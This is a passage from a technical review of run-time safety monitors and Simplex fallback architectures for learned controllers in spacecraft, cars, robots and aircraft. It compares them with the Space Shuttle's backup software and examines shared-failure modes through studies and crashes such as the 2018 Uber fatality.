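The team tested the design on a pendulum that the controller had to keep upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they calculated a recoverable set. The rover's environment was too complicated for this calculation, so its monitor used limits on speed and on the distance to nearby obstacles. The fallback handled the networks' unsafe behaviour on both machines, but a physical fault in the shared chip or a mistake in the hypervisor could still disable both areas.

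Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe a similar combination for a spacecraft. A small neural network learned through trial and error in simulation to point the spacecraft. Researchers often start with pointing because a mistake may turn the solar panels or antenna the wrong way, which is less dangerous than a collision. A "watchdog" examines the network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about to deteriorate. Separate guardrails use run-time assurance to enforce hard limits on what the spacecraft may do.

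The team tested the controller in simulation, then on the flight processor, then with real control hardware, and then in orbit. At each stage, the controller's commands affected what it observed next, so the tests could reveal mistakes that built up over time. But when Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues wrote, the team had not yet added faulty sensors or actuators to the hardware tests, so those tests could not show how the system would respond to them.

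### Neural and black-box Simplex

Two variants try to reduce needless takeovers. In one, *neural Simplex*, the safe controller sends a limited amount of information to the neural controller. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), this helps avoid unnecessary switches to the safe controller. It also creates a new connection between the two, so designers have to make sure a mistake in the safe controller cannot mislead the neural controller.

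Jäger and colleagues explain that *Black-box Simplex* checks whole sequences of commands while the machine is running. It does not calculate a recoverable set in advance. A car, for example, could combine its next move with a plan for stopping afterwards, and make the move only if the whole sequence is safe. If the check fails or takes too long, the car follows the last stopping plan it found to be safe.

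This method can allow more of the learned controller's commands because it uses the machine's actual situation instead of a cautious calculation that covers every situation. But it needs much more computing during operation, and a small onboard computer may not finish the checks in time. The delivery robot's system combines the two approaches as a compromise, doing the difficult calculations in advance and then selecting the results that apply to the bends ahead.

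### How this differs from the Shuttle

The Shuttle's backup and a Simplex backup share the same basic idea, but they hand over control in very different ways.

| Feature | Shuttle backup | Typical Simplex backup |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a takeover | A crew member presses a button | The monitor rejects a command |
| Time available to decide | Seconds | Often a fraction of a second |
| Return to the primary | Only in orbit or on the ground | Often automatic after recovery |
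| Data from primary to backup | Replies to sensor requests, the cycle count and some other values | Proposed commands |
| Data from backup to primary | None from its software | None required, although some designs send some |
| Restriction on the primary before takeover | None | It must keep the machine inside the recoverable set |

A person may not have time to decide whether to switch from a learned controller to its backup. The delivery robot's monitor had to act half a second or more before a violation, while the Shuttle crew in the 1981 simulation took ten seconds. An automatic monitor can act in time, but it can also take over by mistake, which is why the Shuttle's designers dropped automatic switching.

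Automatic return makes a needless takeover less harmful than it would have been on the Shuttle. The delivery robot's network regained control within about a second. Returning control too soon could make the machine switch rapidly between controllers. Jäger and colleagues therefore let the network resume control only when the robot is in a small region close to its path, well inside the larger region where the fallback could recover it.

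The Shuttle's backup relied on PASS to request sensor data. Nesti and colleagues' general design also reverses this dependence. The safe area reads the sensors and operates the motors, so the neural network depends on it for data.

The most important difference is that a Simplex monitor restricts the primary controller before anything has gone wrong. PASS could put the Shuttle into a state from which the backup could not recover, for example by firing steering jets that had no propellant. A Simplex monitor would have had to reject the commands that led to this state, which would have required an accurate model of the propellant valves as well as the vehicle's flight path and made the monitor much more complex.

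Sha sees this restriction in the Boeing 777, whose normal control laws are more complex than a secondary set based on those of the older 747. Sha argues that under the normal laws, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary laws can handle. This limits normal flight somewhat but keeps the simpler laws usable as a backup.

### What aviation guidance accepts

ASTM International's standard practice F3269 gives developers a recognised way to design run-time assurance, which is supervision meant to keep complex aircraft functions within safe limits. Developers who follow it must still satisfy the aviation authority to get an aircraft approved.

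Grosvenor and colleagues summarise recent European and US guidance on learned components in aviation, citing publications from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024 and 2026, a 2024 document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a joint process standard that the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are still developing. By their account, these documents and research on run-time assurance in space all favour the same pattern, in which an independently designed monitor supervises the learned component, hard limits constrain it, and a person stays involved.

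Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that the material they compare, which also covers nuclear power and national security, is not a single certification system. It includes concept papers and roadmaps as well as proposed rules. They also present their own product in the paper, and it follows the same pattern, so they have an interest in emphasising the agreement. Their summary supports the view that run-time assurance has a place in the guidance, but not the view that a monitor is enough to get a neural network approved.

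Aviation already allows software certified to a lower level to send commands to software certified to a higher one. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest software level, that takes commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C because of its complexity. The combined system still has to meet Level A. A developer could make a similar argument for a neural network under a verified supervisor, but would have to show that the supervisor can handle any command the network might give.

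Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification, but warn that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The less reliable that controller is, the more reliable its backup must be, and the more testing it takes to demonstrate that reliability. The target for an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a neural network made a potentially catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 hours, its backup would have to correct all but one in a million of those mistakes. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three million takeovers without a failure. If the network made such a mistake only once in 100,000 hours, it would take about 30,000.

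## What failures can a learned controller share with its safety layer?

A learned controller and its primary safety layer can fail together because they share sensors, assumptions about physics, requirements, training data or hardware. Training can also cause joint failures, because the mistakes that remain as the controller improves may be the ones its monitor handles worst, even if the monitor has its own sensor and was written by different people. The Shuttle had some counterpart to each of these causes except the last.

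| What the two layers share | How they can fail together | Nearest Shuttle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors or state estimate | A wrong reading makes a dangerous command look safe to both | PASS and the backup used the same sensors |
| Physics | Both overestimate what the machine can do | The same guidance laws and weak aerodynamic models |
| Requirements | Neither guards against a hazard that nobody listed | A propellant valve sequence that nobody foresaw |
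| Training data or simulator | Both are weak in situations missing from the data | Shared ground software and test data |
| Computer, clock or actuators | One fault disables or misleads both | The cycle count and the steering jets |
| Nothing, but the controller keeps training | Training removes the mistakes the monitor catches best | None |

### The same sensors or state estimate

Conventional safety monitors check a machine's decisions but often assume its estimate of the surroundings is correct, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. This is risky when the estimate comes from a neural network, which can be wrong with high confidence.

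Suppose the warehouse robot that must stay one metre from a shelf overestimates the distance by 1.5 metres. Its barrier function limits its speed to the estimated distance minus one, so the rule still allows 0.5 m/s when the robot touches the shelf. The safety layer does its arithmetic correctly throughout and never detects a violation.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers while the driver supervises, has crashed on public roads when its driving software and the detector meant to catch that software's failures failed at the same time. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, including a fatal one in November 2023. According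 to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed more crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The investigation has not established why the detector missed these failures. The most likely explanation is that it depended on the same cameras as the driving software, but a badly chosen warning threshold could have had a similar effect. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that better software could catch some of these failures without another sensor.

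On 2 July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla how the detector recognises a poor view and how quickly it warns the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, and at that stage the failure was still an alleged defect.

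The Shuttle's two programs read the same sensors, but Orr lists software errors, so we can't tell from his list how often a bad reading would have misled both. The closest error he lists, from March 1983, involved guidance values that PASS supplied in the wrong order, which would have misled only the backup. IBM had released the change that caused the error without checking how the backup would read the values, and engineers found the mistake as soon as they ran the two programs together.

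### The same physics

The car in the earlier braking example needs 39.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. If snow or worn brakes halve its braking to 3 m/s², the distance becomes

20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 3) = 6 + 66.7 = 72.7 metres

Suppose the learned controller trained in a simulator with the stronger brakes, and the monitor's formula assumes the same braking strength. When the car is between 72.7 and 39.3 metres from an obstacle, both layers treat the situation as recoverable, although the car can no longer stop in time. The car crosses this range in 1.7 seconds. If the monitor orders full braking at 39.3 metres, the car will still hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. This would happen even if both layers had perfect sensors and separately written code.

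This is a calculation, not an experiment. Jäger and colleagues' fault tests on the delivery robot, whose monitor ignored wheel slip and motor delays, measured what happens when a monitor's model of the physics is wrong. They did not measure how often a learned controller makes the same errors.

On the Shuttle, PASS and the backup used the same basic laws for ascent guidance. The simulators also shared a weakness, which affected an error found in July 1986. During an emergency return to the launch site, PASS needed 480 milliseconds in an intermediate program to prepare its data for gliding flight. If the orbiter was already travelling between 2,500 and 3,200 feet per second, PASS left that program too soon and ran some ascent routines alongside entry routines.

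IBM tried to reproduce the failure in a realistic simulated flight, but the simulated Shuttle went out of control before reaching the point of failure. Orr attributes this partly to the lack of a simulated pilot and partly to the imprecise aerodynamic models in all the simulators. He judges that the backup should have worked if the vehicle was still recoverable, but engineers had no reliable model for predicting whether it would be.

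### The same missing requirement

A monitor can check only what its designers specified. According to Ferreira and colleagues, designers normally start with a general aim, such as preventing a factory robot from colliding with a person, and turn it into a rule about quantities the monitor can measure. In this case, the robot must stop if its laser detects any obstacle within its braking distance.

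This step is much harder for a car in traffic. A simple laser rule can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be useless. Designers might therefore write separate rules for pedestrians and vehicles and use a neural network to tell them apart. But a network that learned a fixed list of categories has no correct answer for anything outside the list. Ferreira and colleagues describe the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose training data had no category for dogs. If the monitor's rules use the same list, no rule covers the dog, even if the camera's image is clear.

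Developers can also build unstated requirements into the way they score a monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) notes that tests of image classifiers commonly treat every mistake as equally harmful, and that developers rarely state such assumptions. A monitor could score well by catching many harmless mistakes while missing the few that matter. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives an example of a harmless mistake, in which a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

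These examples show how shared failures happen, but not how often. The best-documented accident of this kind is that of Ariane 5. Its two inertial units followed a specification that left out the new trajectory, although neither unit used machine learning.

The error found on the Shuttle in September 1987 shows how an omission can survive careful review. Engineers had noticed that the requirements did not properly cover a crew changing from one kind of abort to another while PASS was rearranging the propellant valves. A task force agreed on what the software should do and revised the requirements, and IBM implemented the revision correctly. But nobody had considered one sequence of events, in which PASS would open the propellant link when the main engines shut down. The backup could not have helped because the steering jets would already have had no propellant. Orr does not record whether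 the backup's requirements had the same gap.

### The same training data or simulator

Some safety layers are also trained. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the learned component and predicts how risky the component's output is. If the predicted risk is high, the machine can switch to another system or restrict its actions.

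Such a monitor learns from examples, and its developers are likely to use the data or simulator they already have. Any situation missing from that source is missing from both layers' training. A pedestrian detector that learned from summer pictures may fail on people in winter coats, and a monitor that learned from the same pictures will have no examples of that failure. A second camera would only produce another clear picture of the same coat, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that a spare sensor does not solve this kind of problem.

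Testing in the same simulator will not reveal the gap either. The delivery robot stayed within its limit in simulation, and only tests on the physical robot showed what the equations lacked. The robot's monitor was not trained, so the experiment supports this route only indirectly. A direct test would be to train two monitors for the same controller, one on the controller's own data and one on data from elsewhere, and compare how many of the controller's failures each missed.

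The Shuttle project depended heavily on ground software to build and test PASS, although PASS did not learn from data. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that flawed ground software could hide errors in the flight software or introduce new ones. The backup team also reused many PASS tests, and in one case both programs gave the same wrong answer.

Mission data could hide an error too. A mistake in the guidance for transatlantic aborts entered PASS with the software for the fifth flight, but for several years the constants loaded for each mission kept the faulty code from running. A new set of constants activated the code, and a crew discovered the error in the simulator in March 1987. Earlier tests had missed the error because their data could not trigger it.

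### The same computer, clock or actuators

A safety layer on the same computer as the learned controller can stop when the controller crashes, run late when the controller takes too much processing time, or lose data that the controller overwrites. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used prevents much of this by giving each side its own part of the chip, but the two sides still have to exchange data. In 10,000 timed samples, the slowest read of the neural network's output took almost twice as long as the fastest, and the slowest write of its input took more than twice as long as the fastest write. A monitor that allowed only for the average delay could therefore miss its deadline.

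The best-documented failures of this kind come from conventional software. In April 1986, developers found that when a crew member typed an invalid number on one of the entry displays, PASS correctly displayed an error message but then used the number anyway. This overwrote tables that its operating system needed. Testers had checked the message on the display, so they missed the overwritten tables. The backup would have worked because it ran on a different computer with a different operating system.

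A check can also disable the computer it is supposed to protect. Each PASS computer kept two copies of a record of which data buses it commanded, and stopped itself if they differed. Another routine could erase the data for one copy while a change of buses was pending. This could happen during only three milliseconds out of every 160, but in October 1986 it caused two healthy computers to stop in the simulator.

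A clock error can affect both layers without stopping either. This happened in April 1981, when the Shuttle's backup software took a late cycle count from the primary software (PASS). A monitor that uses a learned controller's time stamps could similarly accept old sensor readings as new.

Separate computers do not help if both controllers need the same damaged actuators. Three of the errors on Orr's list would have left the Shuttle's steering jets without propellant, whichever program was in control. One of them could also have overloaded the electrical system during entry. Likewise, if a learned controller overheated a drone's motors with violent manoeuvres, its fallback would have to land with the same hot motors. The drone example is an inference from the Shuttle's record.

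### Training changes which failures remain

Developers often retrain a learned controller while leaving its monitor unchanged. They may then assume that they can measure the two separately. If *c* is the rate at which the controller would crash without a monitor, and *m* is the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents, the crash rate of the whole machine is

*c* × (1 − *m*)

The share *m* is called the monitor's *coverage*. If coverage stayed the same, every reduction in *c* would make the machine safer. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used a simulated car to test whether coverage does stay the same, and found that it fell as the controller improved.

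The car's controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. Its monitor used no machine learning. It measured the distance and relative speed of objects ahead with lidar, a laser scanner that the controller did not use, and braked when the car came too close for its speed. Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training, then tested each version as follows:

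1. The controller drove alone through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.
2. The simulator recorded the controller's actions and repeated each trip with the monitor running.
3. The monitor could brake only during the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This ensured that an earlier false alarm could not change the trip and prevent the crash from arising.
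4. The team counted how many of the crashes the monitor prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two best drivers without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: version 2 → 5 | Monitor's coverage: version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor: version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
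| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

On its own, the later controller clearly drove better than the earlier one at every level of traffic, but the car crashed more often when the later controller was combined with the monitor. In normal traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42 percent, so the car would have stayed about as safe if the monitor's coverage had dropped from 76 to about 59 percent, but coverage dropped to 57 percent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the later controller caused 26 percent fewer crashes than the earlier one on its own, but 18 percent more with the monitor.

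Multiplying the monitor's coverage, as measured with version 2, by version 5's crash rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 percent too low.

Suppose, for example, that an early controller gets into 100 dangerous situations. In 80 of them, it is too close to the car in front, and the monitor prevents 90 percent of the crashes. In the other 20, someone steps out from the side, and the monitor prevents only 20 percent. The monitor prevents 76 crashes in total, and 24 remain.

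If training eliminates 60 of the situations with a car in front, 40 dangerous situations remain, and the monitor prevents a crash in 22 of them. Its coverage has fallen to 55 percent, but the machine is safer because only 18 crashes are left. The machine becomes less safe only if the situations that the monitor handles badly become more frequent. If the controller also learned to drive faster, and this raised the number of situations with pedestrians from 20 to 30, there would be 50 dangerous situations, half the original number, but 26 crashes.

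A fall in coverage is therefore not harmful in itself. The worse results with version 5 suggest that some crashes the monitor could not prevent became more common, but Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type. The fall in coverage is too large for chance to explain easily. The increase in the car's crash rate is less certain, especially in normal traffic, where it was only 4 percent, and the paper gives no margin of error. But the crash rate rose at all four levels.

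Further training did not always make the car less safe. With the monitor, the fifth version crashed less often than the first at every level of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues stress that even their best controller was unrealistically dangerous, and they do not expect the same numbers in real vehicles. All five versions came from a single course of training, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

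The test may also have overstated the monitor's benefit, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. On a real road, unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8 percent between the first and fifth versions. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would make the monitor brake at a dangerous moment.

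Guerin and colleagues similarly warn that a monitor tested with one learned model may not work as well with another. They therefore measure the danger the monitor removes separately from the danger that remains. The two add up to the danger of the unmonitored model. For version 2 with twice the vehicles, the monitor removed about 0.52 crashes per kilometre and left 0.17. For version 5, it removed 0.31 and left 0.20.

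*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) reports a more encouraging experiment with a neural controller deliberately given too little training, so that some of its commands would have made recovery impossible. A Simplex monitor took over when necessary while the controller kept learning, with a reward that encouraged it to avoid takeovers. After 1,000 retraining runs, the monitor took over only once in the next 1,000 runs.

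This result shows that the controller learned to stay within the monitor's limits, but the number of takeovers does not measure coverage. Unlike the lidar brake, the monitor protected a mathematically derived recoverable set, so further training should not weaken the monitor unless the machine enters situations where the assumptions behind that calculation are wrong.

Training a controller to avoid takeovers could be more dangerous if the monitor misses some dangers, because the controller would learn from alarms only about the dangers the monitor detects. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that using a monitor's alerts in training might further reduce the monitor's coverage, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

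The Shuttle had no counterpart to this because PASS did not learn. Programmers changed it often, but each change had a written description, whereas retraining a network leaves no record of which behaviours have changed. In principle, removing errors from PASS could still have left the ones the backup handled worst. The surviving records are not detailed enough to test this. IBM recorded 2,764 errors in PASS before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 could have destroyed the vehicle, but he has no list of those 55, so he cannot compare the backup's early and later coverage.

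### Safety layers that caught errors despite sharing inputs

Sharing a sensor matters only when the sensor fails or its data is misinterpreted. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the neural network and the monitor both used the pendulum's measured state. When the team pushed the pendulum, the monitor detected that it was leaving the safe region and switched to a simple controller, which steadied it before the network took over again. Both layers could safely use the same readings because the readings were correct.

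A neural network can also be an effective safety layer. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a neural filter that corrects a learned driver's commands to keep the vehicle at a set distance from obstacles. In simulation, three unsafe drivers almost never hit an obstacle when the filter was used, even when obstacles appeared in a different pattern from the one used to train the drivers. The filter's safety guarantee came from a mathematical derivation, so it did not depend on the drivers' training examples. But the guarantee covered only obstacles. *ShieldNN* leaves protection against hitting the edges of the course for future research, so the filter was not required to stop a driver from running off the course.

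Sharifi and colleagues tested a trained monitor that used the outputs of the component it watched. In one of their two simulated cases, an aircraft had to stay within five metres of a runway's centreline, and a neural network estimated its distance from the line using camera images. The monitor used the network's recent estimates and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun to forecast a range for how far the aircraft would stray, then used the pessimistic end of that range. In the other case, a car had to keep to its lane. In both cases, the most accurate of the four forecasting models was good at predicting imminent violations and fast enough to be practical.

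This is good evidence that a learned monitor can recognise when another network's outputs are leading to trouble, but weaker evidence that it could do so from the same sensor alone. In the aircraft case, the monitor also received the aircraft's recent distances from the centreline, calculated from GPS positions, which could reveal drift when the camera network was wrong. The monitor was also trained on simulated runs, so its accuracy on a real runway would depend on how well the simulator reproduced the conditions that cause the camera network's errors.

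## Can an independently written monitor catch the shared failures?

A hand-written monitor can catch many failures that come from gaps in a learned controller's training data, because it does not learn from that data. It can catch failures caused by bad sensor readings, wrong physics or missing requirements only if it has its own sensors, measurements or list of hazards. The most fully developed example is Perception Simplex, which uses lidar and simple geometry to look for obstacles that a self-driving car's main software has missed. Evidence from real vehicles includes a fatal crash in 2018, when the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off, and a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

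### Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian. The team therefore designed a monitor to find obstacles that the driving system misses.

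This monitor needs only the distance to an obstacle's nearest point and the part of the road the obstacle blocks. It does not have to identify the obstacle. The team set a strict limit on overestimates of the distance because they may lead to a crash, whereas underestimates make the car brake too early.

The monitor uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which separates obstacles from the road as follows:

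1. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. The lowest beams hit the road.
2. The algorithm draws a line between each pair of neighbouring points in the stack and calculates its slope. On a flat road the line is level, and on the back of a truck it is vertical.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the higher point as part of an obstacle.

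When two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope must go from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. That is far above the 10-degree threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the surface, detection also depends on the angle between that point and the last point on the road.

The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller for two of them to hit it. Bansal and colleagues calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line above all the results. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

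*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

The guarantee holds only if each beam returns from the first solid surface it meets, which may not happen in fog or dust, or if the surface is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. The obstacle must also be wide enough for the beams to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for one lidar in the study, and at least one beam must hit the road in front of it. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and remove false alarms, and a mistake in those steps could discard a real obstacle.

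### How the guarantee sets a speed limit

The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If *D* is that distance minus a small safety margin, *a* is the car's braking rate and *L* is the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the team's simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the published speed limit implies that it was certain to detect the rear of a car, 0.75 metres high, only within about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions. (All but the first figure are calculated from the formula.)

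| Assumption | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| As published | 17.7 m/s |
| The delay is 0.05 seconds | 17.4 m/s |
| The car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 12.9 m/s |
| Haze cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres | 12.1 m/s |
| A denser lidar detects the obstacle at 75 metres | 33.4 m/s |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because the slowest measured runs of the monitor's software took about 0.05 seconds in total, excluding the wait for new lidar data. The last row is also plausible, because with the 64-beam lidar from Waymo's public driving data, the minimum detectable height stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres.

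Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that dense fog cuts a lidar's range to a hundredth of normal, which would be one metre in this case. The simulated lidar was 2.3 metres above the road, so its beams would not reach the ground and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Tests of Perception Simplex

The team first tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. The scenes contained 7,565 sightings of obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the lowest beam to reach the road. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. The comparison had missed 153 because the human-drawn box was misplaced or larger than the obstacle, and ten because the detector had split one vehicle into two parts.

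The detector missed no obstacles in these scenes, so it could not have missed one that a learned detector also missed. But many of the sightings were of the same obstacles in successive frames, and the sample contained no bad weather.

The second test used Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. A car approached a stationary vehicle from ten distances and at eight speeds, with ten runs of each combination. The team deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects and compared the results with those of a car that braked immediately. At starting speeds below the limit, the car crashed only where immediate braking would also have failed. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

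The deletion reproduced the effect of a missed obstacle but not its cause. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor responds correctly to a miss, but it doesn't measure how often real conditions would make both detectors fail. It also included only three speeds below the limit (5, 10 and 15 m/s).

### One kind of failure and one response

Perception Simplex brakes only if the driving system has missed an obstacle and the car could hit it before stopping, so that the car doesn't stop for every object in range. The monitor added only a little braking in a test where the driving system worked correctly and the obstacle was in the next lane.

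However, under this rule the monitor doesn't intervene once the driving system has detected an obstacle, even if the system then responds badly. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes if the driving system misses the deer, but releases the brakes if the system then detects it, even if the car will hit the deer. Their reason is that hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into other traffic, and the monitor can't determine which is better.

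The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a car crossing a junction, although braking would usually reduce the speed of impact. In an emergency, the monitor can only brake to a stop, which may be dangerous on a busy motorway.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

The monitor also cannot distinguish one lane from another. *Synergistic Simplex*, a later design from the same research group, addresses this by giving the monitor the driving system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor then brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away.

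Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified learned outputs, because an error in the driving system could then spread to the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* uses a *dependency graph* to decide which outputs the monitor may use. Each point is a function, such as lane detection, with arrows to the functions that depend on it. Faults can spread along these arrows. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at the planning or control function that moves the car.

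| Where the learned function is in the graph | Example | Can the monitor use its output? |
|---|---|---|
| No path connects it to the learned obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| It feeds the obstacle detector | Processing of raw sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both detectors |
| It depends on the obstacle detector | Refinement of the detected obstacles | Excluded, because the link would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

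In the proof, *f*₁ is the chance that a wrong lane estimate by itself makes the car fail, *f*₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle makes it fail without a monitor, and *f*₃ is the chance that a wrong lane estimate misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

| System | Chance of failure if only the obstacle detector is wrong | Chance of failure if the lane estimate is wrong too | Example |
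|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | *f*₂ | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | *f*₁ | 20% |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

The new design therefore keeps the original guarantee, which covers only a fault in obstacle detection. If the lane estimate is wrong as well, the car is less safe than with Perception Simplex but at least as safe as it would be without a monitor.

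In simulation, with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and in seven out of ten with the lane estimate. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance in about one in 50 such experiments. Without a monitor, the car completed all ten runs and took about 10.5 seconds instead of 15. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, while both monitored versions always stopped.

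*Synergistic Simplex* also lets the monitor report a missed obstacle to the driving system and request a new plan before braking. In a separate simulator, the car completed its route this way in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both links together in one car.

### Are lane and obstacle detection independent?

In the dependency graph, two functions are independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other, even if they have a common source. In the experiment, one neural network performed both lane and obstacle detection using the same camera and lidar data, so a fault in the data or in a shared part of the network could affect both functions.

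For example, low sun might hide both the lane markings and a stopped car. The driving system would miss the car and misplace the lane. The monitor's lidar would detect the car, but the monitor would use the wrong lane estimate and place the car in the next lane, so it would only release the throttle. Perception Simplex would have braked. The rules forbid the monitor from using a function that feeds the obstacle detector, but here a fault in such a function reaches the monitor through the lane estimate.

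The proof is still valid because it assumes a correct lane estimate. The experiment also assumed that no sensor failed. *Synergistic Simplex* defends the lane assumption by comparing it with the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car with a wrong lane estimate is already in danger. But brakes do not usually fail for the same reason as an obstacle detector. Ferreira and colleagues mention an attack in which black lines painted on a road make a learned system see a lane that does not exist.

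Suppose the driving system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and misjudges one lane in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both happen once in a million. If half of the missed obstacles come with a wrong lane estimate, both happen once in 2,000. The graph doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, so developers would have to measure how often the errors coincide on real drives.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components report when conditions make their output unreliable. The monitor could then ignore the lane estimate and brake for any nearby obstacle, as Perception Simplex does. This would help with errors that the network flags, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong output.

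### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the following sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
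|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change, the system disregarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 | The system found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. |
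| 1.2 | Steering around her was no longer possible. The system recognised an emergency but suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Its design ruled out hard braking unless this could prevent the collision. |
| 0.02 | The operator, who had been looking down until about a second before impact, took the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |

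Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands.

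Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun emergency braking 1.4 seconds before. It would have avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally. The system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going, and to reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would not have been enough to bring the impact below 10 mph. But even a much smaller reduction could have made the collision less severe.

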